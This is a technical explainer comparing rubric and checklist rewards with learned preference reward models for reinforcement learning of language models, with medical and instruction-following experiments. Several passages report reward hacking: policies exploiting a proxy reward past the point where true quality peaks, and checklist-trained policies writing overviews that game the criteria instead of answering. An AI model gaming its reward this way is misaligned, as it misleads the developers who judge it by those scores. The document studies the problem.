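# Rubric rewards and learned preference reward models compared on held-out quality

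## The two kinds of reward and what held-out quality means

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by letting it answer prompts, scoring the answers, and making the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often score an answer by checking the result. Medical advice, research plans and short stories rarely have one right answer to check against, so developers need another source of scores. One option is a *preference reward model* (also called a scalar reward model), a second neural network that gives each new answer a single number. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has picked the better one. The other option is a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A judge model checks one answer at a time against the rubric, and the resulting score is the *rubric reward*. A rubric that uses yes/no questions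 instead of criteria is called a checklist.

Rubric scores and preference reward model scores both approximate what people want from an answer. The model being trained, called the *policy*, can learn to score higher on either without becoming more useful, so a rising training score is weak evidence that its answers are improving. *Held-out quality* is better evidence because it measures the trained policy's answers in a way that wasn't used in training.

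### The preference reward model

The usual recipe, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out before changing it, starts with a language model that already follows instructions. The model writes two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$, and a labeller picks one. Developers then take a copy of the model and add a final layer with one number as its output, the reward $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the rewards to the labeller's choices:

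$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the two answers have rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and the model predicts a 73% chance that the labeller prefers the first. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimizing

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

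where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one they passed over. In the example the loss is 0.31 if the labeller did choose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second, so a surprising choice moves the network more.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%. A reward on its own therefore doesn't measure whether an answer is acceptable. The training data also doesn't usually record *why* a labeller chose one answer over the other. If labellers lean towards longer or more neatly formatted answers, the network learns that too, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a main reason for trying rubrics instead.

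### The rubric

Suppose a rubric has $k$ criteria with weights $w_j$, and let $c_j$ be 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it fails. The rubric reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that meets only the first and third gets 4/6, or about 0.67. For a prompt that lists a patient's symptoms, *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests heavy weights for naming the right diagnosis and recognizing an emergency, and a light one for mentioning the typical treatment.

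Judging each criterion separately and summing the results is called *explicit aggregation*. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge sees the whole rubric, weighs the criteria itself, and returns one overall score, say from 1 to 10. Explicit aggregation is easier to inspect, but the judging work grows with the number of criteria, and somebody has to choose the weights. Gunjal and colleagues used 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones, and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. A plain sum also can't disqualify a response for a single failure, so missing a safety criterion lowers the score only by that criterion's weight. Implicit aggregation can in principle handle such cases, but it hides how the judge weighed the criteria.

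Some rubrics come from language models rather than experts. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, working from a reference answer. A rubric reward can therefore be wrong because the criteria are flawed or because the judge misapplies them. The judge that applies the criteria during training is called the *training judge*, or the verifier in some papers.

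### Where the reward enters training

Whatever the source of the reward, the standard objective is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the penalty as a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model.

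Most of the rubric experiments use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method from DeepSeek. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, and the training judge or reward model scores them all. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely (*Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey). If four answers earn 5/6, 4/6, 4/6 and 1/6 on the rubric above, the average is 3.5/6, so the update makes the first three more likely and the last less likely.

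A constant added to every reward for one prompt cancels out in this arithmetic, so a preference reward model's lack of a fixed zero does no harm here. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Such ties are a risk with rubrics because a short list of yes/no criteria allows only a few distinct scores. Zhang and colleagues worry in particular about ties between excellent and very good answers.

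DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. It takes pairs of chosen and rejected answers and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy itself, with this quantity in place of the reward:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly when the policy ranks the pair incorrectly. Either kind of scorer can still be used before the update to label which answer is chosen. So two DPO runs can compare a rubric with a preference reward model even though neither run computes a reward during training.

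### Over-optimization

A policy trained long enough against an imperfect reward tends to exploit its flaws. The classic measurement of this effect is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Having people grade answers at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers replaced human graders with a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" scorer. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimized the policy against one of these learned proxies while tracking both the proxy's score and the gold score.

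At first the two rose together. Then the gold score peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. That last stage is *over-optimization*, and *reward hacking* is the behaviour that causes it: the policy produces whatever the proxy overrates. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning with

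$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α sets the early gains and β (a different quantity from the penalty coefficient above) the later losses. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly beat chance at predicting the gold scorer's choices.

The policies in that work were GPT-3 models, but its design is still in use. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and up to 300,000 comparisons. It found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed for the policy. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further divergence adds no gain and risks over-optimization. Taken at face value, the formula implies that going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons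 raises the maximum achievable gain by only about a quarter.

In both studies, "quality" means the score given by the gold scorer. The studies show how a policy diverges from the source of its reward model's labels, which is easier to isolate than whether that source tracks what people want. Both tested only preference reward models, though rubric rewards can fail in the same way.

### Kinds of held-out measure

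The most direct measure is blind human judgment, in which readers compare answers without knowing which policy wrote them, but it is noisy. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,482 blinded reviews in which 200 clinicians compared pairs of medical answers. Agreement between two clinicians looking at the same pair was κ = 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers were unanimous on only 576 of 1,325 pairs. With that much disagreement, a study can easily miss a small difference between two policies unless it is large.

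In rubric-free judging, a model does the same job, comparing or scoring whole answers without a rubric. The usual result is a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one policy's answer to the other's. On the clinicians' pairs, Google's Gemma-4-31B matched the majority of the other reviewers a little better than an individual clinician did (κ of 0.36 against 0.31), which gives the method some support. But a more capable model is not always a better substitute for clinicians. On the pairs where the clinicians were unanimous, Gemma agreed with them 76% of the time, while OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.6 Sol agreed 66% of the time.

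A third option is to grade the answers with rubrics that other people wrote, as HealthBench does. Researchers sometimes also use a *reference judge*, both here and in rubric-free judging. This is a stronger or independent model that regrades the answers and is never used in training.

Tests with known answers remove most of the subjectivity from measuring quality, but they cover only what fits in a short answer, and they contain mistakes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of 56 questions from the physics benchmark PHYBench on which the automatic grader repeatedly rejected the answers. The grader was wrong in 40 cases, the benchmark in 13, and the model in 3.

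### HealthBench and its grader

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a central benchmark in this debate. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, each ending with a user's message for the tested model to answer. Physicians wrote the scoring criteria for each conversation. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and the score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*).

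In one example, a clinician has a hemophilia patient whose joint bleed will not stop and whose blood pressure is dropping. An answer earns 10 points for telling the clinician at once to call for help and loses 10 for failing to direct them to emergency help. It earns 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. An answer that mentions fluids but omits the call for help and the dose scores −3 out of a possible 25.

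Two subsets of HealthBench come up often. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that were especially difficult for leading models. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 general criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is appropriate.

A model, originally GPT-4.1, decides which criteria an answer meets. OpenAI tested it against 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 cases. Its macro F1, which averages performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts, was 0.709 out of a possible 1, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). The grader agreed with physicians 55–75% of the time, the same range as physicians with each other. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the grader matched or beat the average physician in five of HealthBench's seven conversation themes.

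So the grader is about as good as a physician, on a task where physicians disagree in 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagree most often on borderline answers and tend to agree on clearly good or bad ones. Part of this pattern follows from their method, because they measured an answer's quality from the same verdicts. The pattern makes it harder to compare two competent policies, whose answers may differ mostly in borderline ways.

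The validation covers only the 34 consensus criteria, not the far more numerous criteria written for single conversations, on which graders diverge. Gemma-4-31B has a macro F1 of 0.698 on the validation set, against 0.672 for physicians. But when Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues graded the same set of answers with two models, the score on HealthBench Hard was 34.4% with Gemma and 50.2% with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, so HealthBench scores are comparable only under the same grader.

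### GPQA-Diamond and ResearchQA

GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so random guessing yields 25% accuracy on average. It includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes.

*ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) has 21,400 research questions in 75 fields and 160,000 rubric items, which a model wrote largely from published survey articles. When experts compared answers, they agreed with one another 84% of the time. A model judge agreed with the experts 71% of the time without a rubric and 74% with one.

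### Why no measure is neutral

HealthBench scores answers with nearly the same formula as the rubric reward, so a policy trained on rubrics has already practised covering the points that HealthBench's lists are likely to contain. The plainest sign of this is that longer answers score higher. On ResearchQA, Perplexity's deep research system went from 76% to 85% coverage of the rubric items when Yifei and colleagues dropped their request for about 250 words and its answers grew to more than 1,400. In the MeditronFO work, fine-tuning raised one 70-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score by 10 points, but by only 4.6 after a correction for its longer answers. Some of the extra length surely carries useful information, but a rubric with no criterion against padding can't be used to measure how much.

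Pairwise comparison, by contrast, favours policies trained with a preference reward model, because that model learns to predict which answer will win a side-by-side comparison, and a win rate counts those wins. Any tastes the held-out judge shares with the original labellers, in tone or formatting for instance, also help the preference-trained policy, whether or not they make the answers better. Results are therefore more telling when a policy wins on the measure that favours the other method, as when blind readers prefer a rubric-trained policy or a preference-trained policy scores higher on physicians' criteria.

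An evaluation described as held-out can also be closely related to the training reward. Yang and colleagues distilled 29 general health criteria from HealthBench rubrics, trained policies on them, and graded the policies with HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. They chose the physician-written rubrics to avoid circular evaluation, but the criteria came from the same source, so their tests on CSEDB, a separate Chinese medical benchmark, are cleaner evidence. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 both write the training rubrics and pick the winners in the final evaluation, to keep a mismatch between two judges from confounding their comparison of rubrics. Their win rates therefore measure how well each rubric passed on GPT-4.1's preferences, and a different judge might have ranked the policies differently.

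## Medical answers: a preference reward model and rubrics built with the same judge

Few experiments train the same policy on each kind of reward while holding most other things fixed. The closest match in medicine is in an appendix to *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang et al., ICLR 2026). The paper is mainly about writing better rubrics, and the preference reward model is a side experiment that probably got much less tuning than the rubrics.

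The policy in every run was Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that had not yet been trained as an assistant. The researchers trained it with GRPO on 5,000 medical prompts for two passes, sampling 16 answers per prompt in each pass. Both rewards relied on GPT-4.1. It picked the better of two answers to each prompt, and the preference reward model, built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learned to predict those picks. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics' criteria and set their weights.

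GPT-4.1 was also the final judge. On held-out prompts, it compared each trained policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished assistant that Alibaba built from the same base model. Every policy lost to this strong baseline more than half the time. The second measure was HealthBench.

| Training signal | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model, pairs from the policy itself | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
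| Preference reward model, pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Preference reward model, both sets of pairs | 30.7% | 0.3032 |
| First-draft rubrics | 21.7% | 0.3004 |
| Rubrics refined on one pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.4% | 0.2912 |
| Rubrics refined on one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 0.3163 |
| Rubrics refined on four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 0.3348 |
| Rubrics refined on four pairs from diverse strong models | 34.4% | 0.3513 |
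| Supervised fine-tuning on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 25.8% | 0.3094 |

The first rubrics GPT-4.1 wrote, from the prompt alone, did slightly worse than the ordinary preference reward model on HealthBench and five points worse on win rate. Revising them against a pair of answers from Flash-Lite, the weaker Gemini model, barely changed either result. With a pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the revised rubrics matched the ordinary reward model on win rate and did slightly better on HealthBench. Only the rubrics that GPT-4.1 had revised against four pairs of strong answers beat every preference reward model on both measures.

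The best rubrics led the best preference reward model by 3.7 points on win rate and by 4.8 points out of 100 on HealthBench. The win-rate lead is smaller but more persuasive, because win rate ought to favour the preference reward model, while HealthBench ought to favour the rubrics. However, GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, which makes that lead less persuasive. The table has no margins of error, so the smallest gaps may well be chance, such as the 0.7 points of win rate between four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best preference reward model.

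### From a first draft to a refined rubric

GPT-4.1 writes the first draft of the rubric. Its instructions call for yes/no criteria that each cover one point and have a weight from 1 to 3, and suggest that an answer should fail about half of them. Strong answers can fail far fewer, as the paper's worked example shows. A young girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of her eye and a long history of using decongestants now has chills, double vision when she looks sideways, and a congested optic disc. The likely diagnosis is cavernous sinus thrombosis, a clot in a vein channel behind the eyes, caused in her case by an infection. Two Gemini 2.5 Pro answers named it, and each scored 18 out of 20 on the nine first-draft criteria, losing 2 points for omitting a disclaimer about seeking medical care.

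To break such a tie, GPT-4.1 receives the prompt, the current rubric and both answers, with a note that the rubric doesn't separate high-quality answers well enough. It may add, reword, split or delete criteria, and it returns a complete new rubric. The instructions don't indicate which answer is better. In the example, it returned twelve criteria worth 27 points. One new criterion, worth 2 points, required urgent imaging (a contrast CT or an MRI scan) to confirm the diagnosis. Another, worth 1 point, required a mention of other nerves that the clot might affect. Only the first answer got credit for these two criteria, and it scored 25 points to the second answer's 22.

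For the best rubrics, GPT-4.1 went through four pairs in this way. Each prompt had a pool of 16 answers written by models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others, and the procedure chose the best pair from that pool for each round. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote just under 14% of the answers used in the last round, more than any other model.

The refined rubric clearly separates the two answers about the girl, but it may not rank them correctly. In the versions that the paper prints, which may be abridged, the first answer doesn't mention the other nerves or the girl's earlier eye pain. Linking that pain to an infection is worth 3 points, and only the second answer does so, tracing the infection to the tear duct. A strict grader working from the printed text would take 4 points off the first answer, leaving it at 21, one point behind the second. This is only one case, but it shows how a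 finer rubric can replace a harmless tie with a clear preference for the worse answer if the judge is generous with credit.

Zhang and colleagues also classified the changes that GPT-4.1 made during refinement. Pairs from the weaker Gemini model accounted for 57% of the added penalties and 67% of the outright corrections, which were rare. Pairs from the stronger model accounted for 56% of the changes that split a complex criterion into several simple ones and 55% of those that raised the standard of evidence. Most of these shares are close to half, so the two sources led to broadly similar edits.

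### Why errors among the best answers cost the most

The argument for refining rubrics on strong answers rests on a theorem. Take all the answers that the starting policy might give to a prompt and rank them by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A flawed reward puts the same answers in a different order. Let $f(q)$ be the position that the reward gives to an answer of true quality $q$, so that $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of the answer that the reward places at $u$. Under the usual KL penalty with coefficient β, ideal training multiplies the probability of an answer at position $u$ by the weight $w(u) = e^{u/\beta} / [\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)]$. The average true quality of the trained policy's answers is then

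$$Q = \int_0^1 w(u)\, f^{-1}(u)\, du$$

which is also its win rate against the starting policy. The exponential weights make the top of the ranking matter far more than the rest. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of the reward's ranking has 63% of the total weight, and the bottom half has 0.7%. The KL divergence, on the other hand, doesn't depend on $f$ at all. Two flawed rewards can therefore move a policy equally far from its starting point with very different results.

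Suppose that one reward ranks every answer correctly except that it reverses the order of the best 40%, and that another reverses the worst 40% instead. The formula gives these values as the penalty weakens and optimization gets stronger:

| β | KL divergence | Reward's own score | True quality, best 40% reversed | True quality, worst 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
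| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| towards 0 | unbounded | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

When the reward ranks the best answers in reverse order, true quality rises at first because the reward still steers the policy away from bad answers. It then falls towards 0.60 as the policy settles on the answer that the reward ranks first, which is the worst of the top group and sits at the 60th percentile of true quality. Gao and colleagues measured this same rise and fall, and here it comes entirely from mistakes among good answers. The other reward puts just as many answers out of order, but its mistakes don't matter under strong optimization.

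Ties do less damage than reversals. If a reward gives the same top score to all of the best 40% of answers, training doesn't favour any of them over the others, and the policy ends up at their average, 0.80. A first-draft rubric that gives two strong answers 18 out of 20 each has roughly the same effect. It no longer helps the policy improve, but it doesn't push the policy towards the worse answer.

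A similar result holds for problems with checkable answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers a simpler kind of optimization, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of $n$ sampled answers. Suppose that correct answers have a higher average reward than wrong ones ($\mu_c > \mu_w$), but that the rewards of wrong answers vary more ($\sigma_w > \sigma_c$). Choosing from a few samples then helps. With enough samples, though, the top score usually belongs to a wrong answer that the reward model badly overrates. For normally distributed rewards whose averages differ by $\Delta$ and whose standard deviations differ by $s$, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

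$$n^{*} = e^{\Delta^2/(2s^2)}$$

If the averages are 1 unit apart, this happens at about 7 samples when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and at about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. Modest improvements in how a reward scores its most overrated answers can therefore allow far more optimization before quality suffers.

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues leaves out an important kind of error. It assumes that the reward depends only on true quality, so two equally good answers always get the same score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) instead models a flawed reward as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious part, such as a preference for long answers. Optimizing this sum can make answers worse even though the reward looked predictive on its training data. Ranking excellent answers more accurately doesn't necessarily remove this problem, which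 can affect a rubric's judge as well as a preference reward model.

To test whether refinement improves the rubrics where the theorem requires it, the researchers measured how often the rubrics agreed with the judge, whose verdicts they treated as ground truth. They used pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, with strong answers from Qwen3-8B and weak ones from the untrained base model. On the strong pairs, first-draft rubrics agreed with the judge 40.3% of the time, compared with 49.2% for rubrics refined with four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47.9% for rubrics refined with four diverse pairs. Agreement on the weak pairs rose less, from 66.2% to 68.9% and 69.8% respectively.

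Ties counted as mistakes, so the rubrics weren't necessarily worse than a coin toss on the strong pairs. But this also means we can't tell from the figures whether refinement reduced ties or reversals, and reversals do much more harm by the argument above.

The single-pair rubrics fit the theory best. Rubrics built from a pair from the stronger Gemini model were more accurate on strong answers than those built from a pair from the weaker one (45.8% against 42.2%), slightly less accurate on weak answers (66.7% against 67.9%), and produced the better policy. The four-pair rubrics fit it less well. The diverse version was a little less accurate on strong answers, yet its policy did better on both held-out measures. A gap of 1.3 points on 1,000 prompts is within noise, so this is weak evidence against the theory. A more serious limitation is that the accuracy test covers only rubrics. Without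 the same figure for the preference reward model, we can't tell whether errors among the best answers explain its weaker results.

### The source and number of preference pairs

Strong answers helped the rubrics but hurt the preference reward model. For the reward model, replacing the policy's own answer pairs with pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro cut the win rate by 4.4 points and the HealthBench score by 2.4. This is probably because the reward model was trained only to compare Gemini's answers with one another and then had to score the much rougher answers of Qwen3-8B-Base. A rubric criterion such as naming the right diagnosis applies equally well to both models' answers.

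Three of the runs used two Gemini 2.5 Pro answers per prompt, so they allow a comparison of the methods on the same kind of material. Using the answers as a preference pair gave a 22.4% win rate and a HealthBench score of 0.2798. Using them as examples for supervised fine-tuning gave 25.8% and 0.3094, and using them to refine a rubric gave 26.5% and 0.3163. The paper's main results table has a different score for the supervised baseline, so its narrow loss to the rubric is weak evidence. The wider gap between the rubric and the preference pair is probably the experiment's best evidence that rubrics are a better way to use another model's answers.

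Combining both sources gave the preference reward model 10,000 pairs. The win rate was 3.9 points higher than with the policy's own pairs alone, while the HealthBench score didn't change. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned from the Gemini pairs to favor superficial features that raise a judge model's ratings. That is plausible, but GPT-4.1's ratings may also reflect real qualities that HealthBench's criteria miss. The combined run also changed both the amount and the source of the data, and separating the two effects would require a run with 10,000 of the policy's own pairs.

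Experiments with DPO partly support the idea that a policy's own answers make better training pairs. In *CroCo* (2026), EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when the pairs came from its own answers. With pairs from another model, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that the advantage varied between models and stages of training. The policy's own answers worked better in a second round of training, after a first round on other models' answers.

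The number of pairs was also small. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others have trained good preference reward models on other models' answers with far more data. One work they cite, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), used 26 million pairs, about 5,000 times as many as the basic medical run. People verified a small set of labels, which guided language models in labelling and filtering the rest. The resulting reward models had at most 8 billion parameters and used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The best outperformed all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks. The version built on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3 on these, compared with 70.4 for GPT-4o as a judge. So a network of the size Zhang and colleagues used can rank answers well, at least outside medicine.

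They argue that specialized fields such as healthcare rarely have data on that scale. This is true of human labels, but their labels came from GPT-4.1, which could have labelled many more pairs for the same 5,000 prompts at some extra cost. Aouad and colleagues used 300 pairs for each of their 1,000 prompts. Under their scaling law, going from 5,000 pairs to 300,000 would raise the maximum achievable gain by about 22%. The law still fitted well when random noise flipped a third of the labels. It may not carry over exactly, since Aouad and colleagues selected the best of many sampled answers rather than training a policy, but an increase of that size could plausibly close part of the gap to the refined rubrics.

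### Unequal help from larger models

For the rubric reward, a judge larger than the preference reward model scored every answer against its rubric throughout training. With 5,000 prompts, 16 answers per prompt and two passes, that comes to 160,000 answers. The preference reward model, an 8-billion-parameter network, learned from GPT-4.1's verdicts on 5,000 or 10,000 pairs of answers, then scored 160,000 new answers without further help from GPT-4.1.

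The rubrics can also contain facts that a small network may not have learned. One prompt asks how much fluid to give a dehydrated one-year-old who weighs 6 kg, and its rubric lists the correct infusion rates, 180 mL per hour for the first hour and 84 mL per hour for the next five. The judge only has to look for those numbers, while a preference reward model would have to encode the dosing rule, and its training data for that prompt is a single verdict that one answer beat another. The rubric here works much like an answer key, and the paper's rules for choosing prompts encourage such cases by excluding open-ended tasks and favouring prompts with an objectively better answer. Some of the rubrics' advantage must come from the medical knowledge of the models that wrote and applied them. A run in which the same large judge scored answers without a rubric would show how much, but the appendix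 doesn't include one.

The choice of Llama for the preference reward model may have held it back too. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 different reward models. Most of the decent ones brought it to about the same level, but results dropped sharply when the reward model started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, even though Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same base model. Zhang and colleagues used a Llama reward model with a Qwen policy, and those two are much less closely related. Malik and colleagues didn't test medical prompts or reward models with a different tokenizer from the policy's, so the size of any penalty here is unknown.

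Training for too long may also have hurt the medical preference reward model. Developers have typically trained preference reward models for one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting. Malik and colleagues found that more than one pass can help, and eight of their eighteen best models were trained for two. The medical model was trained for ten, which gave it ample opportunity to memorize its 5,000 pairs.

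### Longer training

In separate, longer runs in medicine and finance, Zhang and colleagues looked at when over-optimization begins. The finance benchmark was PRBench, another set of expert-written rubrics. Policies trained on first-draft rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly on both the win rate and the benchmark. Policies trained on rubrics refined with several diverse pairs declined only late in training.

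Ties alone don't easily explain the early decline. Under the theorem's assumptions, quality levels off when the reward fails to separate the best answers. For quality to fall, the reward has to score worse answers above better ones. So the less refined rubrics, or the judge applying them, were probably ranking some answers in the wrong order or rewarding something unrelated to quality.

The paper's claim that rubrics "substantially mitigate" over-optimization rests on these curves, which only compare rubrics with other rubrics. They are good evidence that refining rubrics delays the decline. They can't show that the decline starts later with rubrics than with a preference reward model, because the researchers published no such curve for the preference-trained policies.

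## Everyday instructions: checklists against two leading reward models

The medical preference reward model had at most 10,000 training pairs, which leaves open how rubrics compare with a better-trained one. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun et al., 2025) compares checklists with two established reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM. In July 2025 they ranked 4th and 24th on RewardBench, a public leaderboard that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score.

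Every main run started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter assistant from Alibaba. The researchers took 130,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and had the model write two answers to each. A scorer picked the better answer, and DPO trained the model on those choices. The runs differed in little besides the scorer.

### Checklists built from failures

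Viswanathan and colleagues build a checklist of yes/no questions for each request, defining a requirement as anything whose absence would make an answer fail. Asking a language model to turn the request directly into questions is simpler, but the result may just repeat the request. In their method, four small Qwen models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, first answer the request with varying success. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then reads their answers, lists the ways an answer could fail, and gives each question a weight from 0 to 100. If a user asks for a sentence with the word "dense", the questions include whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75).

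The researchers compared the two kinds of checklist on 50 requests and preferred the failure-based one 56% of the time and the direct one 38%. Training with failure-based checklists also gave better results on two of three tests. On FollowBench, which sets requests with up to five constraints, the policy trained with them met every constraint 75.3% of the time, against 72.8% with direct checklists. On IFEval, which mostly tests formatting rules, direct checklists left the policy slightly worse than before training. The two kinds tied on InFoBench, another test of detailed requests. One explanation the researchers offer is that an assistant like Qwen already handles most of what a request spells out, so it learns more from a list of its likely failures.

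In early experiments, policies trained on checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer. An overview can game a checklist by touching on every listed point while being of little use. In response, the researchers added the same question to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. The question was whether the answer addresses the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a tone that suits the context.

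The universal question effectively adds a small overall judgment to the checklist, and it counts for more when the list is short. It makes up 36% of the total weight for the "dense" request and 19% for a five-question list about dyspraxia in the fire service. Viswanathan and colleagues don't report how common the overviews were or how many remained after the fix.

### From checklist scores to preference pairs

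The 72-billion-parameter model also acts as the judge. It rates the answer on each question from 0 to 100, and the researchers average 25 such ratings to reduce noise. Language models are poor at checks like counting letters, so for some questions the model also writes a short Python program. Its instructions allow a program only where the check would be exact, and suggest declining 95% of the time. If $J_j$ is the average rating on question $j$ and $P_j$ is the program's result (100 for a pass, 0 for a fail), the score for that question is

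$$s_j = \begin{cases} (J_j + P_j)/2 & \text{with a program} \\ J_j & \text{without one} \end{cases}$$

The answer's total is the weighted average of these scores, as in an ordinary rubric reward.

One request was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. The checklist included questions on whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate and complete, each with a weight of 100. The policy gave one correct answer and one jumble of several languages. The program passed both answers, while the judge gave the correct one 95.2 and the jumble 0. Leaving aside the universal question, the totals are about 96 and 25 if the program covered only the first question. Without a checklist, the same judge gave both answers 100.

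The researchers kept the 40% of pairs (about 52,000) with the largest gap on any single question and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each as chosen. With the reward models, they kept the 40% with the largest gap in reward. Grading with checklists took about four days on eight H100 processors, while the DPO training took about three hours. Using five ratings per question instead of 25 cut the grading time by more than half but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

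### How Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM learned

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) started from Google's Gemma-2-27B assistant and trained it for two passes on about 82,000 pairs. Their main contribution was selecting those pairs from a set of 378,000. They also tried seven other loss functions, but none beat the Bradley–Terry loss on average.

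ArmoRM works differently. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, started from an 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model and froze it. On top they fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 separate ratings, including helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code readability. This layer learned from absolute ratings, which keep information that pairs discard: an answer rated 5 against one rated 1 makes the same training pair as a 3 against a 2. A small "gating" network then reads the prompt and decides how much each rating should count. The final reward is

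$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big)$$

where $r_i$ are the ratings and $g_i$ are the gating weights, which sum to 1. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues set each $\lambda_i$ to remove that correlation on a reference dataset. Only the gating network trained on pairs at this stage, with a Bradley–Terry loss.

ArmoRM is already something like a rubric, with the same 19 criteria for every prompt and weights that change with the prompt. The checklists add criteria written for the particular request.

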